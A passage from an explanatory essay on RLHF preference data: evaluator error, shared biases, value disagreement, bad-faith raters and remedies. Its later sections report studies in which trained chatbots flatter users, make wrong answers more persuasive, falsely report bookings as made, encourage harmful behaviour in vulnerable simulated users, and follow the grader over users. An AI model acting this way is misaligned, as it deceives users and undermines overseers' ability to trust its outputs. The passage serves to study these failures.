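| 10% | 58/42 | 150 |
| 20% | 56/44 | 267 |
| 30% | 54/46 | 600 |
| 40% | 52/48 | 2,401 |

These are minimums. With exactly that many verdicts, the result passes the test only about half the time. Raising the chance of passing to 80% requires about 194 verdicts if evaluators make no slips, and about 1,220 if 30% of verdicts are slips.

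The same factor applies to training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied a version of DPO that allows for random flips. They proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to

(1/(1 − 2e)) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Keeping this limit constant as e rises means increasing n by 1/(1 − 2e)². *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) derives the same factor for the simpler task of sorting items into two classes, and proves that no method can avoid it there.

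Slips also distort the scores of a reward model that treats every verdict as correct. When 95% of people prefer one reply, the Bradley–Terry gap should be 2.94, but if evaluators slip 30% of the time, the recorded preference falls to 68% and the model learns a gap of 0.75. For the 60/40 preference, the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.16. Large gaps shrink more than small ones, and at this slip rate none can exceed 0.85. The model still ranks the replies correctly, but it underestimates how much worse a dangerous answer is than a clumsy one.

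### How often evaluators agree

Agreement between evaluators gives a rough idea of the slip rate. If one reply is clearly better and two people slip independently, they agree with probability a = (1 − e)² + e², which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)²

If two evaluators agree at a rate of a, training needs 1/(2a − 1) times as many judgements as it would with evaluators who made no errors. Agreement of 73% would imply that each evaluator errs about 16% of the time and that training needs 2.2 times as many judgements. Agreement of 58% would imply an error rate of about 30%.

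Agreement between evaluators varies widely across recent conversational datasets. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people compared replies in emotional conversations, and pairs of them agreed 57.6% of the time on average. The two who differed most in age, sex and mental health history agreed no more often than chance. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled every turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 comparisons, even though people could also declare a tie.

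Filtering can make published figures look much better than this. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They calculated it after removing outlying verdicts and discarding items on which the remaining three still differed widely. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the individual verdicts behind the earlier *HelpSteer2* and found a kappa of 0.389. For MultiPref, another public dataset, it found 0.268. The *HelpSteer2* evaluators gave ratings, not comparisons, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the filtering probably accounts for much of the difference.

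Evaluators also disagree with the people who design the systems. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 100 votes by users of chatbots that search the web and agreed with 68% of them, excluding ties. Some disagreement is reasonable because only the user knows what they wanted.

In early RLHF projects, evaluators often disagreed with researchers and with each other. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their paid evaluators on the best of four summaries 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the evaluators for InstructGPT, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the test agreed 77.3% of the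 time, so screening does not explain the relatively high figure.

People also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched the PRISM data for cases where one person had rated nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions when the greeting "Hello" was answered with an offer of help.

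The researchers argue that many of these ratings are not mistakes, because the evaluators had no settled opinion and simply gave a number when asked. One evaluator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later rated the same answer 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Averaging such ratings is defensible if they reflect real considerations, but not if they depend on wording or mood.

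### Biases that most evaluators share

Random slips cancel out as judgements accumulate, but shared errors do not. If b is the error that evaluators have in common and σ² is the variance of their individual errors, the average of n ratings has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

Averaging more ratings reduces random error but not the bias that evaluators share. When evaluators compare two replies, more ratings can make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the careful reply is better, but evaluators tend to favor confident replies, so each has only a 45% chance of choosing it. The majority will choose correctly 37% of the time with 11 evaluators, about 16% with 101, and less than 0.1% with 1,001.

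High agreement doesn't rule this out, since people with the same bias agree with each other.

Length and formatting are the easiest influences to measure. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Formatting explains part of that advantage, since lists and bold text had larger effects than length when the analysis included all three.

The largest recent study is French. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a public voting site that the French government runs. They added the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, alongside a score for each model. A difference of one standard deviation changed the odds of winning as follows:

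| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

Each effect on a single vote is small, but adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. The researchers don't conclude that the adjusted ranking is fairer. A longer answer may be more complete, and the adjusted rankings did not match outside tests of ability any better.

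Users' preference for citations is a clearer case of bias. For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether the cited web pages supported the answers' claims. Users favoured answers with more supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.285), but they favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as much (0.273), even though these only make an answer look researched.

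Confidence has a similar effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested this by instructing models to answer either assertively or hesitantly and hiding the instruction from evaluators. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. That could mean good answers sound assertive, so the researchers checked 300 examples themselves, looking for each type of error. The evaluators had missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the hesitant answers contained fewer.

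Later studies of people taking advice from AI support this explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the AI's stated certainty accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in people's confidence in their decisions, while the AI's correctness accounted for about 3%. Neither study asked people to choose between replies, so neither measured the effect on training data.

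Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the opening of a reply can disproportionately influence an evaluator's judgement. People also tend to favour replies that agree with them, so training on their judgements can make a model sycophantic.

A reward model can exaggerate a mild bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined a popular collection of training comparisons. When only one of two replies used a list or similar structure, the structured one won 65.5% of the time. They attribute these choices to people, but according to Wang and colleagues, the collection combines datasets and includes verdicts from both people and language models.

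Researchers had a model rewrite replies to add padding, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest the same. People's choices had a slight negative correlation with these features (−0.12), but reward models' choices had a positive one (+0.36). This suggests that people like some features of style partly because those features usually accompany better content, and that reward models learn to score the style itself highly.

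### Differences in taste and values

Evaluators often disagree for reasons other than error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the disagreements in *HelpSteer2* and MultiPref by cause, allowing several causes for each. The amount of detail in the replies contributed to about 40% of them. When someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, for example, one evaluator may want 350 words of advice and another 50. Vague requests contributed to about 20% of the disagreements, and mistakes in the replies to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in *HelpSteer2*.

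Standard reward models scored one reply above the other by about as much when evaluators were divided as when they agreed, whether the models were trained on majority verdicts or on all the individual ones.

Training can amplify a split in evaluators' preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer a secular reply to a message about bereavement, 40% prefer one that mentions faith, and the starting model writes each half the time. A perfectly accurate Bradley–Terry reward model scores the secular reply 0.41 points higher. Under the drift penalty described earlier, the best policy multiplies the odds of the secular reply by e^(0.41/β). With β at 1, it writes the secular reply 60% of the time, matching the population. With β at 0.1, it writes the secular reply 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer a mention of faith almost never get one.

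In PRISM, a dataset from Kirk and colleagues, participants talked to 21 models, often about controversial subjects. The models' rankings changed with where participants lived, and one model placed seven positions higher among participants in Africa than overall. The researchers also simulated a developer letting a small group choose one model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that served the US sample as a whole at least as well as those chosen by representative groups, but these models served non-white participants worse, which the average rating concealed.

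No model was most people's first choice. In the US sample, the most popular one had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when they saw it with up to three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, and some of the variation in people's choices must come from the kind of inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in the same data. Even so, the result only weakly supports giving everyone the same model.

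Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People chose between four replies to everyday requests, three of them written to express different values. Opinions varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same requests in English. Nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of the people surveyed.

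Disagreement over values affects how developers collect judgements, because evaluators can choose only from the replies they are shown. In 60–80% of cases, four replies from the same model included none that reflected traditional values, or none that emphasised security. Asking one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. In tests where an automated judge supplied the verdicts, models trained on ordinary replies barely moved towards the chosen values. Models trained on the varied replies were judged closer to those values than the original model about 70–90% of the time.

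### One reward or several

A developer could respond to disagreement among evaluators by training separate reward models for different groups, or even for individuals. The case for this is strongest when people want different things and nobody is wrong, as with length, formality or religious language. Averaging their preferences then gives many people a worse reply without benefiting anyone.

One objection to personal reward models is that each person supplies too little data. The typical PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, and the typical evaluator in Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built after their survey, made 67. Detecting a single 60/40 leaning takes at least 96 comparisons, so a personal reward model also has to use data from people who seem similar, and it can then stereotype people.

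Kirk and colleagues point out that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests or with other people's. If someone wants a chatbot to pretend to be human, or to confirm a false belief about tenancy law, a reward fitted to that person's preferences would train it to do so.

Ghafouri and colleagues add that disagreement sometimes comes from an unclear question. If one evaluator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, the developer should write a clearer question instead of training two reward models. Personalising style while holding all replies to the same standard of accuracy avoids the worst of these problems, although tone and content are not always easy to separate.

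In one approach between using a single reward and using many, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. It was better at distinguishing replies that divide people from replies that everyone likes, by 0.16 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A developer could use these predictions to have the chatbot ask what the user wants when replies are likely to divide people.

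### Tired evaluators and borrowed verdicts

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists fatigue among the things that change people's judgements. There are few measurements of its effect on chatbot evaluation, but fatigue matters because errors make verdicts less valuable. A verdict's value is proportional to (1 − 2e)², where e is the evaluator's error rate. If that rate rises from 10% in the morning to 30% by evening, an evening verdict is worth a quarter as much as a morning one but costs the same.

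Evaluators' standards can also drift, as when Cobot's users tired of jokes they had once rewarded. The textbook recommends repeating calibration tasks and auditing verdicts periodically. Drift can be useful if developers direct it. For the safety dataset *BeaverTails* (2023), the team managing the 70 evaluators collected their questions and discussed them with the researchers almost daily. The researchers also clarified the criteria, and agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to about 90% over two months. This process makes the labels more consistent but also closer to the researchers' own judgments.

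An evaluator may also paste both replies into a chatbot and submit its answer. The developer has then paid for human judgement but received a chatbot's. Wang and colleagues banned the practice, but a verdict alone doesn't show how the evaluator reached it. Statistical checks may not catch the practice either. If 20 evaluators consult the same chatbot, they will agree with each other more than honest evaluators do, and a filter that selects for agreement will keep their verdicts and drop the others. For part of their data, Zhang, Milli and colleagues required written explanations and had people audit them, which at least makes the shortcut easier to notice.

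### Evaluators who act in bad faith

A dishonest evaluator does more damage than a careless one because the dishonest evaluator's errors all favor the same side. If honest people prefer reply A by 60 to 40 and a sixth of all verdicts are reversed at random, A still leads by about 57 to 43. If that sixth instead comes from people who always vote for B, the result is a tie. Attackers can also target a subject with few verdicts. A hundred false verdicts are only 0.1% of a dataset of 100,000, but if they all concern a law that has only 150 honest verdicts, they make up 40% of the evidence about it.

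More data does not remove the threat of deliberately corrupted labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) distinguishes labels flipped at random from those flipped by an adversary, who may choose them in response to earlier examples. Enough data can bring a learner's error rate close to zero when the flips are random. When an adversary chooses them, the error guarantee in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) stays near the share of corrupted labels, so corrupting 5% of labels can leave an error rate of about 5% however large the dataset.

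Evaluators can distort the outcome without being hostile, by misreporting their preferences to pull the policy towards what they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the worst case, one such person can make an existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

### What the remedies fix

The most familiar remedy is to collect several judgements of each pair. If three evaluators each err independently 30% of the time, their majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. For training, though, it is better to spread the three judgements over three different pairs. By the (1 − 2e)² measure, where e is the error rate, they are then worth 0.48 of a perfect judgement in total, compared with 0.32 for the majority judgement on one pair. Repeated judgements are more useful for finding out which replies people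 disagree about, which requires the developer to keep the individual judgements.

Another approach is to estimate each evaluator's reliability and weight their verdicts accordingly. When errors are independent, the best weight is ln((1 − e)/e), where e is the evaluator's error rate. Someone who errs 10% of the time then gets more than five times the weight of someone who errs 40% of the time. But error rates are hard to estimate, and measuring them by agreement with the majority penalises people with minority tastes.

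Asking people the same question twice can reveal error without penalising unusual views, because someone with unusual views can still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency in a dataset where people rated how harmful requests were. The less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The link between consistency and harm ratings may be partly an artefact, since a person who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent people would produce better reward models.

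Known-answer checks catch evaluators who aren't reading. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, some pairs included an answer to a different question, and evaluators rated that answer lower more than 97% of the time. Yet crowd workers in the same study overlooked errors in assertive answers. A check detects a shared bias only if it includes something that triggers the bias, such as a confident answer that the developer knows to be false.

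For random slips, developers can correct the training formula itself. If L is the usual DPO loss for a recorded verdict and L′ is the loss for the opposite verdict, Chowdhury and colleagues use

[(1 − e) · L − e · L′] / (1 − 2e)

When e is 30%, this is 1.75L − 0.75L′. Its average over the random flips equals the loss that error-free verdicts would have given. In tests with artificially flipped labels, the corrected method performed better than ordinary DPO at high noise levels. It removes the distortion but still needs more judgements and an estimate of e. It also assumes that every verdict is equally likely to be wrong, whereas people make more mistakes on hard questions.

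None of these corrections removes a bias that evaluators share. Correcting a shared bias requires evidence other than the evaluators' own judgments. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the padded or vague version was always labeled as worse. Reward models' preferences then differed from the majority human preference in 32.5% of test cases, down from 39.4%. This method works only for biases that someone has already identified.

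Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a training method never gives any of k strategic evaluators a reason to lie, the resulting policy can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/k of the benefit of the best policy. Their proof uses a theorem about elections, which shows that if nobody can manipulate a voting rule, either one fixed voter always decides the result or only two fixed options can win.

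One training method leaves people some incentive to lie about their preferences but limits how much they can gain. It uses each person's comparisons to estimate how much they value each feature of a reply, takes the median across people, and chooses the policy that does best under a pessimistic reading of the uncertainty in those estimates. Suppose five people's weights for formality are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. If the last person exaggerates and reports 100, the mean jumps from 3.2 to 22.4, but the median stays at 3. The gain from lying shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons, and the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons both increase. These guarantees assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is a large simplification for conversation.

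Using the median also gives no way to tell a saboteur from a sincere evaluator with an unusual view. If 60% of evaluators want fewer references to faith and 40% want more, the median falls on the side of the 60%, as the result of a majority vote would.

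## Systems that learn to win approval without earning it

Even honest, careful evaluators can push a policy in a bad direction, because training reinforces whatever they approve, regardless of why they approve it. If some bad replies win more approval than good ones, training makes the bad replies more common. Gaming the evaluator in this way requires no intention to deceive, because the policy only has to produce a persuasive bad reply occasionally by chance for the reward to reinforce it.

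Suppose a chatbot starts with four kinds of reply to the tenant's question about the deposit, and evaluators' approval is itself the reward. The values and approval rates here are invented.

| Reply | True value (0–10) | Approval | Share at the start | After mild training | After hard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and correct | 9 | 70% | 40% | 48.2% | 14.2% |
| Vague | 3 | 30% | 40% | 21.7% | under 0.1% |
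| Confident and wrong | 2 | 80% | 18% | 26.5% | 47.1% |
| Confident and wrong, citing an invented law | 0 | 90% | 2% | 3.6% | 38.7% |

The last two columns show the results of the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty. Mild training (β = 0.5) raises the average true value from 5.2 to 5.5, mainly because vague replies become rarer, and raises approval from 56% to 65%. Hard training (β = 0.05) raises approval to 82% but cuts the average true value to 2.2, a drop that a developer who tracked only approval would miss.

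### When training increases sycophancy

Sycophancy is the most studied way of winning unearned approval. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human judgements makes it more common. Their result holds for any trait that a reply either has or lacks. In the notation used here, training changes the share of replies with the trait by

p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

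where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the starting model's replies with and without the trait, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over those two groups, and Z is the average over all replies. The trait spreads whenever m₁ is larger than m₀, which means that replies with the trait are overrepresented among the high scorers. For the confident, wrong replies in the table, mild training adds about 10 points to their initial 20%.

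The formula implies that a model that almost never agrees with false claims is fairly safe under mild training, because p₁ is close to zero. Hard training can overcome that protection, as it did with the invented law, which went from 2% to 39% of replies. Hard training also gives extra weight to extreme scores, so a few sycophantic replies with very high scores can make sycophancy more common even if sycophantic replies score worse on average.

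The reward model learns its preference for agreement from comparisons between a reply that endorses the user's false belief and one that corrects it. This preference depends on the average log-odds of agreement winning, not on how many comparisons it wins, so a few cases where people strongly object to agreement can outweigh many where they mildly prefer it. Suppose agreement wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. The log-odds are about +0.20 in each of the nine pairs and −2.94 in the tenth, so the average is −0.11 and the reward model leans towards correction.

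To measure how often reward models score sycophantic replies above truthful ones, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies endorsing the mistake scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several ordinary replies to each question and kept the highest scorer. Choosing from more replies made the winner more likely to be sycophantic on the questions where endorsements had scored higher, and less likely on the rest, which were the majority. No person judged these replies, so the experiment doesn't show which ones people would have chosen.

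Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training makes a model more sycophantic when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, the arrangement that Lambert questioned, but they did not test this. If they are right, ratings from a chatbot's own users are riskier than ratings from paid evaluators reading other people's messages.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops the behaviour from increasing is β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the tenant example under mild training, the penalty for confident, wrong replies is 0.27, which holds their share at 20%. They prove that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of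 agreement reduced sycophancy when a reward model was used to pick the best of several replies. The penalty requires software that can detect when a user's belief is false, and a developer who had that could already correct many of the errors evaluators miss. A policy can also learn to evade an imperfect detector, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing.

### What people reward

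The theory depends on people preferring agreement. The best-known early evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), which examined the chatbots and preference data of its time. As Shapira and colleagues summarise it, people were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs, even after the analysis accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

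Larger experiments with people have since found a similar preference in personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

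The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that affirmed or challenged them. The Reddit community had blamed their side, but participants weren't told this. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also 10–28% less willing to make amends.

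Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was about 13% higher. Some described it as objective or fair. Making the tone warmer or more neutral did not change the effect on their judgement of the dispute, nor did telling them that a person had written the reply. Developers therefore cannot expect to remove the problem by adjusting style or labelling replies as AI-generated.

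After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's remedies included giving more weight to longer-term satisfaction. If people are also more willing to return to a chatbot that flatters them, measuring that satisfaction by return visits would reward much the same behaviour as a thumbs-up. However, participants reported only whether they intended to return, and the researchers did not track whether they did.

The experiments have other limits. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some of the affirmation may have been deserved. The experiments also lacked a neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings.

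Ratings from real use suggest the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used one of Anthropic's models to find conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. In some, the chatbot agreed that a user was the target of a conspiracy. In others, it called a user's partner toxic or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

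The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down over about a year. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, approval was well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its moral verdicts, because many of them had come back to express regret. A typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition". But approval stayed above average when people had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it.

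These are correlations. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. The raters were also self-selected.

The evidence that users' taste then reaches the policy is weaker. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful deference, and had one of Anthropic's reward models pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. The share of disempowering answers changed little as the model picked from more replies. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which may have offset the pull of short-term approval but did not correct the problem.

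### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Evaluators come to the task with a bias toward agreement. Training may also make them worse at their job by producing errors they can't see. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two small language models of about seven billion parameters each.

One model answered questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens, by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems. In both tasks the researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare true quality with approval. They trained the question-answering model in two separate runs, one using a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other using a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, a stand-in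 for the few simple tests that people usually try.

No person took part in the training. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which version of the model had produced it. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code.

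| Task and training score | Change in approval | False approval rate before | False approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false approval rates cover only problems that both versions got wrong, so a change in which problems the model could solve does not explain the rise. In the first setup, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two options.

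Evaluators put as much effort into judging the trained models as the earlier ones. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. But the models' errors had changed. Before training, the question-answering model often backed a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one option and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its invented statistics looked authoritative. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running a few tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's attempt passed 58.3%, but evaluators could more easily see that it was wrong.

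The false approval rate also rose in the 2011 telephone experiment, but callers there were judging a more competent system. Greater competence can't explain the rise here, because the models were hardly more competent. The researchers also trained versions directly on true correctness. Those versions became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed scores caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

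### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a product of ordinary RLHF that nobody had deliberately induced. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the work, but when they reran the question-answering experiment, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

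They traced this to the code, which cut each story to a few hundred tokens during training. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86–88% of the excerpts no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story at all, so they scored each argument on how it sounded. The policy usually could not find the right answer, so it could raise its score only by sounding better.

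Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version that used Arena votes. They gave both models the whole story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%, the level expected from guessing. They also found that the software had cut short about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

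The original researchers replied that the restrictions were deliberate. They argued that many developers cannot afford to train on long texts, and that real evaluators with limited time cannot check a long article. They still regard the deception as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

The reply doesn't fit this experiment well, though it is reasonable about evaluators in general. The people who judged the answers had the passage in front of them, so the reward models had less information than the evaluators they stood in for. Evaluators' limited time also doesn't explain why the policy should have to answer questions about a story it could not read. The paper did not mention either restriction, and other researchers have cited it as an example of what normal training does.

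The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three setups, and not the one where false approvals rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, although its reward model had the same defect. They blame the original result entirely on the missing text, but one of their own tests complicates this. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance without falling. By their definition, which requires accuracy to fall, the gaming had disappeared even with text missing. That definition would exclude cases where the score rises while accuracy stays at chance, although the answers have not improved.

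They also did not repeat the study with people. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be unusually convincing when it is wrong, and nobody has measured whether the repaired model is. The original finding now supports a narrower claim than its title makes. Training can make a model's errors much more persuasive to real people when the model cannot do the task and the score cannot detect that. Developers who give their models enough information should see less of this on tasks the models can learn. It remains a concern for tasks beyond a model's ability, where evaluators are also likely to struggle.

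### Different behaviour for different users

Carroll, who is sceptical of that experiment, had already co-led one that supports the general worry. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings, so the results below don't measure how real people respond. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round it held conversations, received good or bad ratings, and learned from them through KTO, the method for single approvals described earlier.

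| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | A choice that turned out pleasant at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
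| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At the start, the chatbot showed almost none of the harmful behaviour except in the setting about risky choices, but the behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters developed it too.

In the therapy setting, the researchers made only some users reward encouragement to take drugs, since it is unrealistic to assume that all users would. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour when talking to them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The description did not have to call them gullible for this to happen, as long as something in the conversation distinguished them from other users.

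A policy's replies depend on the conversation, so training can change its replies in one kind of conversation and not in others. The 98% of users who would object never see the harmful replies and can't vote them down. Overall ratings would hardly reveal the change either. If the harmful replies raised approval among the vulnerable 2% from 40% to 90%, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, which would look like a small success in an A/B test.

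Paid evaluators are less exposed to this kind of targeting, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its reply and so can learn only what works on evaluators in general. But when evaluators hold the conversation themselves, their messages can reveal something about them.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. These examples made up as much as 75% of the data but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. They also improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. Those tests had mostly failed to detect the problem even before the safety examples were added. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot's scores matched the original's.

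The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, though, it removed the false confirmations but let through a subtler behaviour that the chatbot then learned, which was to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that had passed. If some of the replies that pass a filter still win approval for bad reasons, training moves towards them.

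A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might catch more, and the researchers caution that the setting about risky choices was not realistic. The study shows that training will produce a model that finds and exploits users like these if they exist, but it cannot show how many there are or how consistently they reward harm. Anthropic's ratings suggest that some real users approve of conversations that may hurt them, but not that any released model has learned to single out those users.

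### Models that follow the grader

In all these experiments, a policy could win unearned approval without representing the evaluator. A more capable model may also learn how its work is graded, and training may make that information influence its behavior more. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves exactly like one that does the task for its own sake, so ordinary tests can't reveal the difference.

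*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test whether a model follows its grader or its users when their preferences conflict. The grader is an automated judge, and none of the experiments involved human evaluators. The researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents said the opposite. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents said the grader rewards, the model is following the grader over the users.

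The documents have to describe both the grader and the users because a model that had read only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing. In early trials without the contrast, such inferences made the results impossible to interpret. To check the final method, the researchers trained models to please one known party and confirmed that the method identified that party correctly on short programming tasks.

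They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions followed the grader more when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The versions' choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

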